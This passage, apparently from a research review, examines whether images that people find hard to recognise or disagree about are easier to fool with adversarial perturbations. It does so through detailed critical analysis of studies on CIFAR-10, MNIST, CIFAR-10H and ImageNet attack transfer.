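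Their tables also support a more favourable reading. One of the weaker classifiers, listed as Engstrom2019, scores 0.024 on its worst class, dogs, and 0.258 on its best, trucks. One of the strongest, a network by Rebuffi and colleagues trained with extra data, scores 0.283 on cats and 0.616 on automobiles. The gap grows from 0.23 to 0.33, but the worst class's score rises from 9% to 46% of the best class's. The Gini coefficient, a standard measure of inequality relative to the average, also tends to be lower in the more robust classifiers. The better defences raise scores more on the easy classes but leave the hard classes proportionally less far behind. The workshop abstract doesn't specify whether "significantly more" is an absolute or a proportional comparison.

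These scores have the same weakness as the plain area, because a mislabelled image scores 0. Shah and colleagues attribute the low scores for cats to how similar cats and dogs look, but they collected no data from people.

### Hard examples in adversarial training

Class averages can hide large differences between individual images. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness*, ranked the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10 by how often a network mislabelled each one during training. Leaving out the 10,000 hardest images during adversarial training raised robust accuracy on test images from 51.80% to 53.36%. Leaving out the 10,000 easiest lowered it to 49.71%.

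They also trained networks on sets of only 10,000 images. With ordinary training, the hard images gave a test accuracy of 77.60%, almost as high as the 78.46% from the easy ones. With adversarial training, the hard images gave a robust accuracy of 8.68%, which is worse than guessing among ten classes, while the easy ones gave 39.56%.

Lee and colleagues explain the difference with a simple linear classifier, in which a hard example is one close to the decision boundary. As an invented example, suppose an easy image is 5 units from the boundary, a hard one is 1 unit away, and an attack moves both 1 unit closer. In their model, the probability assigned to the wrong class rises from 0.7% to 1.8% for the easy image and from 27% to 50% for the hard one. Training on attacked images therefore makes the hard image much harder to learn, but the easy one only slightly harder.

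One argument is that a network trained on hard images memorises them instead of learning features that would help with new ones. In a test of this idea, a network trained on the 5,000 hardest images reached a robust accuracy of up to 100% on them, while a network trained without them scored 0% on the same images. Networks still had substantial robust accuracy on easy images they had not trained on.

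This explanation would fit the workshop's second finding well. Photographs that people recognise slowly tend to be close to an ordinary network's decision boundary, and images close to the boundary gain least from adversarial training. But the explanation starts from closeness to the boundary, so it can't account for why photographs that are hard for people are close to it.

The experiments don't fully connect the two findings either, because networks, not people, determined which images counted as hard. Lee and colleagues' hardest images are the ones that networks most often get wrong, and among such photographs the c-score, a similar measure, did not track viewing time. Choosing images that networks had often got wrong also makes a score of 0% less surprising. Some of these images may be mislabelled, whereas Mayo and colleagues removed mislabelled photographs from their set.

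Hard classes and hard examples also seem to need different treatment. Lee and colleagues and *Towards Class-wise Fair Adversarial Training via Anti-Bias Soft Label Distillation* both use label smoothing, which trains a network to be less than completely certain of the given label. Lee and colleagues smooth the labels of hard examples more, to discourage memorisation. The class-based method smooths the labels of hard classes less, and robust accuracy on the two worst classes improved. The first method aims for average robustness and the second for equality between classes, but their opposite approaches are still a reason not to assume that a result about hard classes also holds for hard photographs.

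The evidence makes the workshop's finding about defences plausible, at least for absolute gains. A direct test would measure each viewing-time group's clean accuracy and normalised area with and without the defence.

### Controlling for difficulty

The workshop study proposes that researchers control for the difficulty of their test images, both when they measure how effective an attack is and when they weigh a defence's gain in robustness against its loss of clean accuracy. If a defence affects easy and hard images differently, its average benefit depends on how many of each the test set contains, regardless of why hard images are vulnerable.

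Suppose a defence raises robust accuracy by 5 percentage points on easy images and lowers it by 10 on hard ones. Overall robust accuracy would rise by 3.5 points on a test set with 90% easy images, but fall by 2.5 points on an evenly divided set. Standard test sets contain mostly easy images. Mayo and colleagues suspect that this is partly because annotators must agree quickly on a label, which tends to exclude hard images.

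In Lee and colleagues' experiment, leaving out the hard training images raised robust accuracy by about 1.6 points but lowered clean accuracy by 2.5. In their theoretical model, all of the lost clean accuracy is on hard images. If that is also true of real networks, leaving out hard training images would look worse on a test set with more hard images.

A report that followed the proposal would first give the number of test images at each viewing time. For each group, it would then give clean accuracy, robust accuracy at several values of ε and the normalised area, for the same network design with and without the defence. It could still give overall accuracy, which is the average of the group accuracies weighted by group size, but an average can hide a weak group. Shah and colleagues' class scores combine in the same way, and two of the five ImageNet classifiers they tested have a respectable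 overall score but at least one class whose score rounds to zero.

The main practical obstacle is the shortage of hard photographs. Mayo and colleagues paid participants about $15,000, or $3 per photograph, to measure the difficulty of 5,000 photographs, and they estimate that measuring a few hundred images from a new test set would cost hundreds of dollars. A few hundred images are enough to describe the set's mix of difficulty. But if that mix resembles theirs, a sample of 300 would include only about 40 or 50 photographs that people need 10 seconds to recognise, and a robust accuracy near 50% on those photographs would have a margin of error of about 14 percentage points. The public viewing-time collection has about 590 such photographs, of which ResNet-50 labels roughly 250 correctly. A comparison limited to those 250 would have a margin of about 6 points.

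## Images that people judge to be good or poor examples of their class

Showing people several pictures of the same kind of thing and asking them to pick the best and worst examples takes less effort than timing viewers. *Distribution Density, Tails, and Outliers in Machine Learning* (Carlini, Erlingsson and Papernot, 2019) used this method before Mayo and colleagues ran their viewing-time experiments, with different images, different networks and a stronger attack. The images people picked as the worst examples tended to need only a small perturbation to change class. The tendency is moderate, and handwritten 1s are an important exception to the idea behind it.

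### Distance as a measure of typicality

The idea comes from Stock and Cisse (2017), in *ConvNets and ImageNet Beyond Accuracy*. They reasoned that an image must be very representative of what a network has learned about a class if the network still labels it correctly after many attack steps. An image whose label changes after one step probably fits the class badly. They attacked ImageNet photographs with up to ten small FGSM steps, and called those still labelled correctly at the end "prototypes" and those that changed label after one step "criticisms". Few photographs keep their correct label under such an attack. In a related test, ten steps cut the accuracy of ResNet-101, a deeper version of ResNet-50, from 77.31% to 7.96%.

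Stock and Cisse tested whether these choices made sense to people by showing online workers six classes, with six sample images of each, and asking which class a further image belonged to. Workers chose correctly 57.06% of the time when the samples were three prototypes and three criticisms, 55.02% when all six were prototypes, and 49.80% when the samples were random.

Stock and Cisse conclude that the attack picks out images that represent a class better, but their evidence is thin. The best result beats random samples by 7.3 percentage points, but each score has a standard error of about 3.2 points, so the gap is only about 1.6 times its own standard error, short of the usual threshold of two. Adding criticisms raised the score only for images chosen by attack and lowered it for the two other selection methods, although Stock and Cisse write that it always helps. The task also measures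 how well a set of images teaches a class, which is not quite the same as whether people find those images typical.

An image can be typical for a network without being typical of its class. Stock and Cisse inspected some of the prototypes and criticisms for "basketball". About 53% of the training images for that class show at least one black person, compared with 78% of the prototypes and about 20% of the criticisms. The network had learned a skewed version of the class, and an image's distance to the decision boundary reflected that skew. Some photographs that people would find ordinary may therefore be easy to attack because the network is biased.

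### Adversarial distance and four other measures

Counting attack steps gives only a coarse ranking. Carlini and colleagues instead ranked images by the size of the smallest perturbation that the Carlini and Wagner attack could find, which they call adversarial distance. They usually measured this distance in the L2 norm, since the L-infinity norm was faster but less accurate. The more precise search took 10 to 100 times as long as Stock and Cisse's method. They applied it to MNIST, CIFAR-10, ImageNet and Fashion-MNIST, which contains small greyscale pictures of clothing in ten classes.

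They compared adversarial distance with four measures that need no attack:

- Retraining stability is how little a network's output for an image changes when its developers continue training it on a different set of images.
- Ensemble agreement is how closely the outputs of many separately trained networks match.
- Confidence is the highest probability that each of those networks gives to any class, averaged over the networks.
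- The private-training measure is the largest amount of privacy protection, which adds noise during training to hide the influence of any single image, at which networks still reliably label the image correctly.

The five measures correlate strongly overall, but the one that correlates most strongly with adversarial distance varies by dataset. On MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, adversarial distance correlates very strongly with retraining stability. Carlini and colleagues suggest that both depend on the image's distance to the decision boundary. Retraining moves the boundary, and an attack moves the image towards it.

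On ImageNet, adversarial distance correlates most strongly with ensemble agreement and confidence. Carlini and colleagues think this is because ImageNet is a much harder task, so a network's initial confidence is a better indicator of how close an image is to the boundary. On MNIST, confidence is less informative because networks give most digits, including mislabelled ones, a probability of 0.999 or higher.

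Carlini and colleagues found that the rankings stayed broadly the same when they changed the network's design. They rejected a measure based on when in training a network learns each image, because different designs produced different orders. Mayo and colleagues later used a measure of this kind, the c-score, and found that it tracks viewing time. That finding came from a single ResNet-50, so it may depend more on the network than a result based on adversarial distance would.

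### What people picked

The human study covered MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10. On each screen, an evaluator saw a grid of nine random training images from one class, labelled with the class name. Some evaluators always picked the best image in the grid, and others always picked the worst. The study had 400 people assess over 100,000 images. The sample form has 30 screens, which would come to 108,000 images if all 400 people completed it, so the study probably collected about 12,000 choices.

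Carlini and colleagues then ranked the images by adversarial distance and divided them into tenths. On MNIST, 25% of the "worst" choices fell in the most easily attacked tenth, compared with about 10% expected if people's choices were unrelated to adversarial distance.

Many grids contain no image from that tenth, so people could not always have chosen one even if they agreed perfectly with the ranking. The chance that nine random images include at least one is 1 − 0.9⁹, or 61%. The observed 25% is therefore well above the 10% expected by chance but far below the maximum.

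Disagreement between people explains only part of the shortfall. In a side study, Carlini and colleagues showed 50 evaluators the same grids. Agreement was 80% on the worst image and 27% on the best, compared with 11% by chance. If agreement on the worst image were 80% for every grid, and the most popular choice were always the image with the smallest adversarial distance, about half of all "worst" choices would fall in the most easily attacked tenth, twice the actual share. Adversarial distance seems to capture some, but far from all, of what makes a digit look bad to people.

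People agreed little on which image was best, which suggests that many good examples look about equally good. No measure could predict those choices well, so the choices of the worst image are a more useful test.

In all three collections, evaluators tended to pick poorly represented images as the worst examples of their class and better represented ones as the best. Their choices correlated with all five measures, so the result is limited evidence about attacks in particular. People may be responding to something that also affects confidence and retraining stability and has no special connection to perturbations.

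### Judged difficulty and recognition difficulty

Carlini and colleagues describe the task as choosing the most or least representative image, but they told evaluators to choose as "worst" any image that did not belong to the named class or, if all nine belonged, the one that was "hardest to tell what it is". An evaluator following these instructions would not choose an ostrich as the worst bird merely because it is unusual. The "worst" choices therefore reflect recognition difficulty more than the word "representative" suggests.

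The evaluators knew the class before they looked and compared only nine images with one another, so their judgements do not measure how hard an image is to recognise. The hardest of nine images can still be easy to recognise, especially in MNIST, where almost all the digits are clear.

The images are also much simpler than the household photographs in the viewing-time experiment. MNIST and Fashion-MNIST contain single digits and garments on plain backgrounds, and CIFAR-10 photographs are tiny. Carlini and colleagues computed their measures for ImageNet but did not include it in the human study. *Estimating Example Difficulty Using Variance of Gradients* (2022) gives some indirect evidence about larger photographs. It scores images by how much a network's gradients vary, and those that score as easy tend to have less cluttered backgrounds and more typical viewpoints. The score involves no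 attack, so this result suggests only that a network can separate typical photographs from unusual ones.

### Mislabelled and memorised images

Another problem is that people were instructed to pick an image from the wrong class first, so their "worst" choices may include mislabelled images. If mislabelled images are easy to attack, they could produce a link between the "worst" choices and adversarial distance even if correctly labelled images showed none. Label errors are common, and *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets* documents them across ten widely used datasets.

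By a rough calculation, a labelling error rate of a little over 2% on MNIST would be enough to produce the whole 25%, because nearly one grid in five would then contain a mislabelled digit. This assumes that evaluators always pick a mislabelled digit when they see one and otherwise choose without regard to adversarial distance, and that every mislabelled digit is in the most easily attacked tenth.

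MNIST probably has far fewer errors than that. At an error rate of 2%, more than 1,200 of the 60,000 training digits would be mislabelled, and under the same assumptions most of them would be among the 5,000 easiest to attack. But a network that Carlini and colleagues trained on only those 5,000 digits reached nearly 99% accuracy on the test set. They also found that mislabelling 10% of the digits lowered accuracy by about 10%. Mislabelling is therefore unlikely to explain most of the MNIST result.

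It could matter more on Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, where Carlini and colleagues describe many of the outliers as misleading or ambiguous, and several as mislabelled. Some of the "shirts" in Fashion-MNIST look like dresses or shorts. Repeating the analysis without such images would show how much of the link remains.

A network can memorise an odd training image together with its label, which also complicates results from training images. Carlini and colleagues looked for "memorised exceptions", images on which the ensemble measures are high but the boundary and private-training measures are low. About 10% of the 5,000 most extreme outliers fit this description. The network has probably learned to apply the label only to that image and very similar ones, so a slight change is enough to make it predict the class the image otherwise resembles. A network that had never trained on a dress-like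 "shirt" might call it a dress. How easy the image was to attack would then depend on how clearly it looked like a dress, and it could even be hard to attack.

Training on poor examples also affects how robust a network is on other images. On Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, Carlini and colleagues found that networks trained on 5,000 well-represented images were about twice as robust as those trained on 5,000 outliers. This fits Lee and colleagues' finding that hard examples contribute little to robustness, although Carlini and colleagues used ordinary rather than adversarial training. The networks trained on well-represented images were only about as robust as one trained on the full dataset, so the gain came from avoiding a training set made up mostly of outliers.

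### Handwritten 1s

Typical images are not always far from the decision boundary, even in a class that networks recognise with near certainty. Carlini and colleagues found that networks have extremely high average confidence on the handwritten 1s in the MNIST test set, yet small perturbations are enough to turn them into other digits. Memorisation cannot be the reason, because these are test images.

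The estimate d ≈ m/‖g‖ allows for this, because a large output margin gives little protection if it shrinks quickly as the image changes. If a 1 and an 8 had the same margin but the 1's shrank four times as fast, the network's confidence in both would be about equal, but the 1 would need only a quarter as much change to be misclassified.

Carlini and colleagues do not explain why 1s are so fragile. One possible reason is that a 1 contains little ink, so a short extra stroke can turn it into something like a 7, and a stroke that covers few pixels has a small L2 norm. An attacker would probably have to add or remove more to change an 8.

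The 1s matter for the wider question because some of the evidence about human difficulty, such as the main result in *L-WISE*, concerns a network's scores or accuracy, not the size of the perturbation needed to fool it. A network may be less confident on images that people find hard without those images being easier to attack, so perturbation size has to be measured separately.

The 1s may also be a direct exception to the link between human difficulty and ease of attack, because they are easy to attack and most people would presumably find a handwritten 1 at least as easy to read as any other digit. However, the study did not measure how quickly or accurately people read the different digits. The "best" and "worst" choices do not show whether 1s are harder to read than 8s either, because every grid contained a single class and evaluators compared 1s only with other 1s.

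Differences between classes can be large. When images are ranked by retraining stability, Carlini and colleagues' figures show about six times as many cats as automobiles in the least representative part of CIFAR-10, and about 14 times as many shirts as trousers in that of Fashion-MNIST. Shirts are easily confused with T-shirts, dresses and coats, while trousers look like nothing else in the dataset. A class may therefore rank low because it resembles other classes, even if its images are good examples.

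Comparing images within a class avoids this problem. Mayo and colleagues did not break down their viewing-time result by kind of object, but Carlini and colleagues' evaluators compared only images of the same class and still tended to pick the easily attacked ones as the worst. This makes it less likely that the link comes entirely from some classes being harder than others, at least for small, simple images.

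## Images whose label people disagree about

CIFAR-10H, the best-known source of data on label disagreement, covers the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10. The people who labelled it had to name each object themselves, unlike Carlini and colleagues' evaluators. There is some evidence that the images people disagree about are easier to attack, but it comes from only about 200 images and one defended classifier. Most research with these labels is about networks' ordinary mistakes or their confidence.

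### Fifty labels for each image

For *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust* (2019), Peterson, Battleday and colleagues collected the labels on Mechanical Turk. Each participant saw 200 images, 20 from each class, and clicked one of ten labels arranged around the image. Participants had no time limit but were told to answer quickly and accurately. After removing 14 people who did badly on obvious test images, Peterson and colleagues had 511,400 answers, or about 51 per image.

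CIFAR-10H uses images from CIFAR-10 partly because they are only 32 by 32 pixels. People make so few mistakes on sharp photographs of clearly different objects that a few dozen answers per image would show little disagreement. Some of the disagreement in CIFAR-10H therefore comes from missing detail, and it may not resemble disagreement about full-size photographs. Even at this resolution, about 30% of the images account for most of the disagreement.

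Suppose that 50 people label a blurry animal, and 35 choose "deer", 10 "horse" and 5 "dog". The shares are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the entropy is 0.36 + 0.46 + 0.33 = 1.16 bits (with rounding). Dividing by 3.32 bits, the highest possible entropy with ten labels, gives a score between 0 and 1, which is 0.35 for this image. If one person out of 51 disagrees with the rest, the image scores 0.04, even if that person only misclicked.

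### Disputed images and ordinary mistakes

Entropy ignores the dataset's official label. Zhang and Evans (2021), in *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty*, use a score that takes it into account:

label uncertainty = 1 − (share choosing the official label) + (largest share choosing any other label)

If the official label of the blurry animal is "deer", its label uncertainty is 1 − 0.7 + 0.2 = 0.5. If the official label is "horse", the score is 1 − 0.2 + 0.7 = 1.5, although the answers and their entropy are the same. A score of 0 means everyone chose the official label, and 1 means another label was as popular as the official one. A score of 2 means everyone agreed on a different label, so the official one is almost certainly wrong. A high score can therefore come from an ambiguous image or a labelling error.

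More than 80% of the test images score below 0.1, and about 2% score above 0.7. Zhang and Evans also write that some 400 images score above 1.2. The last two figures can't both be right, because 2% of the 10,000 test images is only 200.

Zhang and Evans then looked at the images that classifiers mislabel without any attack. For leading adversarially trained classifiers, the average label uncertainty of these images was between 0.17 and 0.23, compared with less than 0.1 for the whole test set. They also trained networks of several designs, with and without adversarial training, and tested them at different stages. As a network became more accurate, the label uncertainty of its remaining mistakes rose. So when there is no attack, the mistakes of accurate classifiers tend to be on images whose label people disagree about.

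Labelling errors could account for part of this. If a picture of a dog is officially labelled "cat", a classifier that answers "dog" is marked wrong, and the image has a score near 2. If 40 of a classifier's 800 mistakes were of this kind and scored 1.8 each, they would add 0.09 to the average. Averaging only the images that score 1 or below would show how much of the pattern comes from real ambiguity.

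### Disputed images under attack

Zhang and Evans come closest to testing whether disputed images are easier to attack. In an experiment on letting classifiers decline to answer, they left out the test images with the most uncertain labels and measured accuracy on the rest. For one adversarially trained classifier, leaving out the 2% of images with label uncertainty above 0.7 raised clean accuracy from 89.7% to 90.3% and robust accuracy, at an L-infinity ε of 8/255, from 59.5% to 60.4%.

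The gains look small because the experiment removes only 200 of the 10,000 images, but they imply a large difference between those images and the others. The classifier classified about 8,970 of the 10,000 images correctly before the attack and 5,950 under attack. For the remaining 9,800, the figures were about 8,849 and 5,919. The 200 disputed images therefore account for roughly 121 correct answers before the attack and 31 under attack, or a clean accuracy of about 60% and a robust accuracy of about 15%.

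Dividing accuracy under attack by clean accuracy, as Kunhardt and colleagues propose, makes the comparison fairer. Under attack, the classifier kept about a quarter of its correct answers on the disputed images and about two thirds on the full set. Because the published percentages are rounded, the first figure could be from about 16% to 37%, but even 37% is well below two thirds. On this evidence, disputed images are easier to attack even when the classifier labels them correctly before the attack.

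Labelling errors are again a problem. Suppose an image's official label is "cat", the classifier returns "cat", and nearly everyone sees a dog. An attack that changes the answer to "dog" counts as a success, even though it makes the classifier agree with people. Zhang and Evans don't separate mislabelled images from ambiguous ones.

Zhang and Evans also compare groups of images at a single ε. They don't measure how the minimal perturbation size changes with disagreement from image to image, so their experiment can't show whether the relationship holds among the many images with only slight disagreement. A rank correlation over the whole test set would show this, but they don't report one.

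Abstaining on disputed images is hard to use as a defence in practice, because nobody has 50 human labels for a new photograph. Zhang and Evans tried to find such images with confident learning, which uses a network's predicted probabilities to detect labelling errors. More than 30% of the images it flagged had a label uncertainty of 0, and fewer than a quarter scored above 0.5.

### The best achievable robustness

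Zhang and Evans also used label uncertainty to estimate the highest robust accuracy that any classifier could reach on CIFAR-10. A classifier's error region is the set of all possible images that it mislabels. An attacker can succeed on any image within ε of that region by moving the image into it. If the error region covers 8% of images and another 10% lie within ε of it, robust accuracy is 82%. The upper limit for classifiers with at least 8% ordinary errors therefore depends on how few other images can lie within ε of an error region of that size.

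Earlier estimates considered every possible region, so the best choice might be an isolated group of clear, typical images, which a trained classifier would be unlikely to get wrong. Zhang and Evans allowed only regions whose average label uncertainty was at least 0.17, roughly the level they had found for images that leading classifiers misclassified. They searched for suitable regions by placing balls (for L2) or hypercubes (for L-infinity) around images in one half of the test set, then measured the result on the other half.

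At an L-infinity ε of 8/255 and a clean error of 8%, the theoretical limit fell from about 90% to about 82%. The best classifier of the time reached 66% with a similar clean error, so the requirement on label uncertainty closed about a third of the gap between the limit and actual performance.

How far the limit fell depends heavily on the setting. With a clean error of 5% and the same ε, the limit fell only from 92.4% to 91.0%, and the 91.0% figure had a standard deviation of 1.0 points over five runs. Under the L2 norm with an ε of 1.5, the limit fell from 91.8% to 82.9%.

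The true limit may also be higher than 82%, because the search builds its region one piece at a time and may miss a better one. A future classifier could exceed the limit if its mistakes had an average label uncertainty below 0.17.

Zhang and Evans suggest that images with uncertain labels may explain the vulnerability of defended classifiers better than the geometry of the images alone. But their calculation uses only distances between unaltered images and does not attack a network. It shows that mistakes on disputed images could expose many of their neighbours to attack, but not that the disputed images themselves need smaller perturbations.

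### Training on human labels

Peterson and colleagues claimed in 2019 that a network might become more robust by learning from human disagreement, if that disagreement contains information about which images lie between classes. They took networks of eight designs, already trained on the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images, and trained them further on the test images, holding back a tenth of the test images in each run. They trained one version of each network on the official labels and another on the human label distributions. For the blurry animal above, the second version's target would be 70% deer, 20% horse and 10% dog.

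They then attacked both versions with FGSM at an L-infinity limit of 4, presumably on the 0–255 brightness scale. The table gives accuracy under attack and the average loss (lower is better), starting with the design whose accuracy gained most from human labels.

| Network | Change in accuracy (points) | Accuracy, human labels | Accuracy, official labels | Loss, human labels | Loss, official labels |
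|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet (preactivation) | +12 | 29% | 17% | 2.6 | 6.3 |
| Wide ResNet | +11 | 35% | 24% | 2.2 | 4.1 |
| ResNet | +8 | 23% | 15% | 3.1 | 6.1 |
| DenseNet | +2 | 19% | 17% | 3.0 | 6.9 |
| VGG | +1 | 8% | 7% | 4.1 | 7.9 |
| Shake-Shake | 0 | 39% | 39% | 2.1 | 4.0 |
| ResNeXt | −1 | 24% | 25% | 2.7 | 4.2 |
| PyramidNet | −3 | 19% | 22% | 2.8 | 5.7 |

Accuracy rose for five designs, fell for two and stayed the same for one. Average accuracy over all eight rose from about 21% to 24.5%. The loss fell for every design, by half on average.

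The drop in loss is weaker evidence of robustness than it looks. Suppose an attacked image has two plausible classes and the wrong one's score is ahead by 6, which gives a loss of about 6.0. Halving every class score cuts the lead to 3 and the loss to about 3.05, but the network still returns the wrong label. The minimal perturbation also stays the same, because the output margin and its gradient both halve. Training on human labels could lower the loss in much the same way, by making the networks' probabilities less extreme. Peterson and colleagues did find that these networks were far less confident in their ordinary mistakes.

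PGD, the iterated attack, removed almost all of the benefit, reducing accuracy to 0% for the networks trained on official labels and 1% for those trained on human labels. The loss rose more slowly for the networks trained on human labels, and Peterson and colleagues concluded that attacking them takes much more effort. But PGD still found perturbations within the limit that fooled them on nearly every image. Their accuracy was higher under FGSM mostly because a single step works poorly on them.

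The attack experiment by Peterson and colleagues also lacks a control, because it compared human labels only with official ones. Human label distributions spread the target over several classes, but so does label smoothing, which needs no human data, so any benefit may come from the spreading alone. On unaltered images, they did compare human labels with other ways of spreading the target, and the human labels generally gave a better match to people's answers.

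By 2021, adversarial training was a much stronger defence than training on human labels. Zhang and Evans give a figure of 66% for the best adversarially trained classifier, which is its robust accuracy under AutoAttack at a perturbation limit of 8/255, twice the limit that Peterson and colleagues appear to have used. Human labels may still improve ordinary accuracy. In networks trained only on CIFAR-10H images, they raised accuracy from 83.5% to 84.5% on other CIFAR-10 images, and from 49.4% to 51.4% on a set of less similar photographs.

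### Disagreement and network confidence

If networks were unsure about the same images that people disagree about, those images would tend to be easy to attack, because the networks' output margins on them would be small. Singh and Pakrashi (2026), in *Does Model Uncertainty Track Human Ambiguity?*, tested whether networks are unsure about those images by comparing eight networks from three design families with people on CIFAR-10H and FER+. FER+ is a collection of small greyscale photographs of faces, and up to ten people assigned each face one of eight labels, such as "fear" or "surprise".

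The correlations in the table are rank correlations with the entropy of the human labels.

| Measure | CIFAR-10H | FER+ |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty of a single network | 0.24 to 0.35 | 0.41 to 0.55 |
| Output entropy averaged over the eight networks | 0.363 | 0.572 |
| Disagreement among the eight networks' labels | 0.315 | 0.421 |
| Images on which all people agree | 35.7% | 28.0% |
| Images on which all networks agree | 83.5% | 56.3% |
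| Images on which all networks agree but people do not | 50.4% | 33.5% |

Networks tend to be less certain about images that people disagree about more, but there are many exceptions. Selecting only images that networks classify with high confidence does not remove the disputed ones. On the 84% of CIFAR-10H images where the networks' average confidence exceeded 0.95, human disagreement averaged 0.057 on the scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.075 for the whole set.

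Singh and Pakrashi emphasise the images on which all eight networks agree and people do not. On CIFAR-10H, counting these images exaggerates the difference between people and networks because a single dissenting answer is enough to count people as divided. If every participant had a 2% chance of clicking the wrong label on any image, at least one of 51 people would do so on 64% of images, which is the share on which people actually disagreed. Random slips can't explain all the disagreement, since they would produce an average entropy of only about 0.04, and people's second choices were often similar animals, such as deer and horses. Still, many of these images are probably not meaningfully ambiguous.

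The number of voters also matters, because eight voters agree more easily than 51. If each person had the same 2% chance of a slip, eight people would all agree on about 85% of the images, slightly more than the eight networks did. Real disagreement is uneven across images, which would lower that figure, so the networks may still agree more often than eight people would. The evidence from FER+ is clearer, because a similar calculation shows that eight people would agree on at most about 36% of the faces, while the networks agreed on 56%.

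Singh and Pakrashi conclude that agreement among networks doesn't separate images people disagree about from images they agree on. It is a poor test for a single image, but the networks did give conflicting labels more often on images people disagreed about. On CIFAR-10H, they did so for 22% of these images and 7% of the images people labelled unanimously. On FER+, the shares were 54% and 19%.

They suspect that the type of label used in training matters. The networks learned FER+ from majority votes and CIFAR-10 from single labels, neither of which showed how divided people were. The correlation may also be weaker on CIFAR-10H simply because people disagree so little about most of its images that small chance differences affect the ranking.

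Singh and Pakrashi attacked no images, so their results concern only the output margin. The results give little reason to expect that confidence alone would create a strong link between disagreement and ease of attack. There could still be a link if the margin shrinks faster with small changes to disputed images, as it may with changes to the handwritten 1s in MNIST.

### Disagreement and reaction time

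Disagreement and the time people need to recognise an image are also different measures of difficulty. In *Growing a Neural Network in Breadth, Depth, and Time*, Butkus, Garzón Gupta and Kriegeskorte (2026) compared both with the processing time of recurrent networks, which process an image in several steps. They penalised processing time during training so that a network would rely on later steps only when these improved its answer enough. The networks learned from official labels, without data on human reaction times.

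For the CIFAR-10H images, the networks' processing time had a rank correlation of 0.299 with people's median reaction time but only 0.156 with their disagreement. With 10,000 images, chance is very unlikely to produce a difference that large, so disagreement and reaction time probably rank the images differently. The correlation with reaction time was still 0.258 after Butkus and colleagues controlled for image difficulty, so it doesn't come only from hard images being slow for both people and networks.

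Part of the difference may be due to measurement. More than a third of the images have a disagreement score of exactly 0, so the score cannot rank them, but their reaction times can still vary. Reaction time is also flawed, because it includes the time needed to find and click a label, and because the image stays visible throughout, unlike in the viewing-time experiment. People and networks also differ on particular classes. People were quick to recognise horses and the networks were slow, although both were fastest on automobiles and slowest on deer.

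Mayo and colleagues' result for viewing time therefore can't substitute for a result about disagreement, or the reverse. CIFAR-10H would allow a direct comparison, because the same participants supplied both the labels and the reaction times. An iterated attack on several networks could find a minimal perturbation for each image. Rank correlations between perturbation size and the two human measures would then show whether ease of attack is related to disagreement, reaction time or both.

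## Images that many networks find easy to attack

Viewing time and label disagreement measure how hard an image is for people, so they do not depend on which classifier is attacked. They can predict ease of attack in general only if some images are fragile for many networks at once. *Identifying Adversarially Attackable and Robust Samples* (2023) calls these images "universally attackable", as opposed to images that are attackable on only one network.

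Experiments with several networks suggest that some images are easy to attack across many networks. Nearly all of the measurements are of machines, so they can show that a general link between human difficulty and adversarial vulnerability is possible, but not that people find the same images hard to recognise.

### Attacks that carry over to other networks

In *Selection of Source Images Heavily Influences the Effectiveness of Adversarial Attacks* (2021), Ozbulak, Anzaku and colleagues started with the 50,000 photographs in ImageNet's validation set and kept the 19,025 that seven networks all labelled correctly. The networks ranged from AlexNet, an early design, to the base and large versions of the then-new vision transformer (ViT-B and ViT-L). They attacked each photograph on each network in turn and checked whether the altered photograph also fooled the other six. A perturbation that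 fools a second network is said to transfer. Seven networks form 42 ordered pairs, so each photograph has a transfer count between 0 and 42 for each attack.

They used PGD, the Carlini and Wagner attack, and MI-FGSM, an iterated version of FGSM that keeps some of the direction of its earlier steps. For each attack, they targeted a randomly chosen wrong class, trying up to five classes. After every step, they tested the altered photograph on the other networks and saved the smallest perturbation that fooled each one.

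The average photograph had about 14.5 transfers per attack, but 585 averaged fewer than 5 and 1,743 averaged more than 25. Each target network can add at most six to the count, so an average above 25 can't come from one or two weak networks. Photographs with higher counts also tended to need smaller perturbations, though the correlation was mild.

Even without an attack, random noise or a uniform change in brightness was enough to change at least one network's label on 9,615 of the photographs, about half. Attacks transferred far more often on these photographs than on the rest.

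### The most fragile and most resilient tenths

Counting transfers for every photograph takes a lot of computing, so Ozbulak and colleagues looked for a cheaper way to identify the fragile ones. They divided the second-highest class probability on the unaltered photograph by the highest. Because of how softmax works, this ratio depends only on the output margin m:

Q = p₂ / p₁ = e^(−m)

Q falls as the output margin grows, from 0.22 at a margin of 1.5 to 0.002 at a margin of 6. Ranking photographs by Q is therefore the same as ranking them by output margin, with the smallest margins ranked as most fragile. Q had a correlation of 0.42 to 0.58 with the transfer count, depending on the attack, and of −0.54 to −0.64 with the L2 size of the perturbation.

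The table shows how often attacks transferred for the tenth of photographs with the lowest Q, for all photographs, and for the tenth with the highest Q. Each figure is an average over 10,000 random samples of 1,000 photographs.

| Attacked network and target | Attack | Most resilient tenth | All photographs | Most fragile tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-L to ViT-B | Carlini and Wagner | 12.3% | 26.7% | 56.9% |
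| ViT-B to ViT-L | Carlini and Wagner | 3.8% | 14.6% | 44.2% |
| ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121 | Carlini and Wagner | 1.2% | 13.6% | 52.7% |
| ViT-L to ViT-B | PGD | 52.6% | 67.2% | 86.0% |
| ViT-L to ViT-B | MI-FGSM | 78.4% | 84.6% | 91.2% |

Ozbulak and colleagues call the resilient photographs "hard images", meaning hard to attack rather than hard for people to recognise. If photographs that people recognise slowly are easier to attack, most of these "hard images" should be easy for people to recognise.

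Ozbulak and colleagues ranked the photographs using only the unaltered versions, so the ranking doesn't guarantee a gap in transfer rates. Ranking them by transfer count would have guaranteed part of it. Comparing the most resilient tenth with the most fragile tenth does make the gap look larger than it is for most photographs. For the Carlini and Wagner attack from ViT-L to ViT-B, comparing quarters instead shrinks the gap from 45 points to 32, with transfer rates of 13.4% for the most resilient quarter and 45.5% for the most fragile. The middle half averages 23.9%, much closer to the resilient end. But leaving out every photograph that any of the seven networks mislabelled probably narrowed the gap, since it removed many photographs close to a decision boundary.

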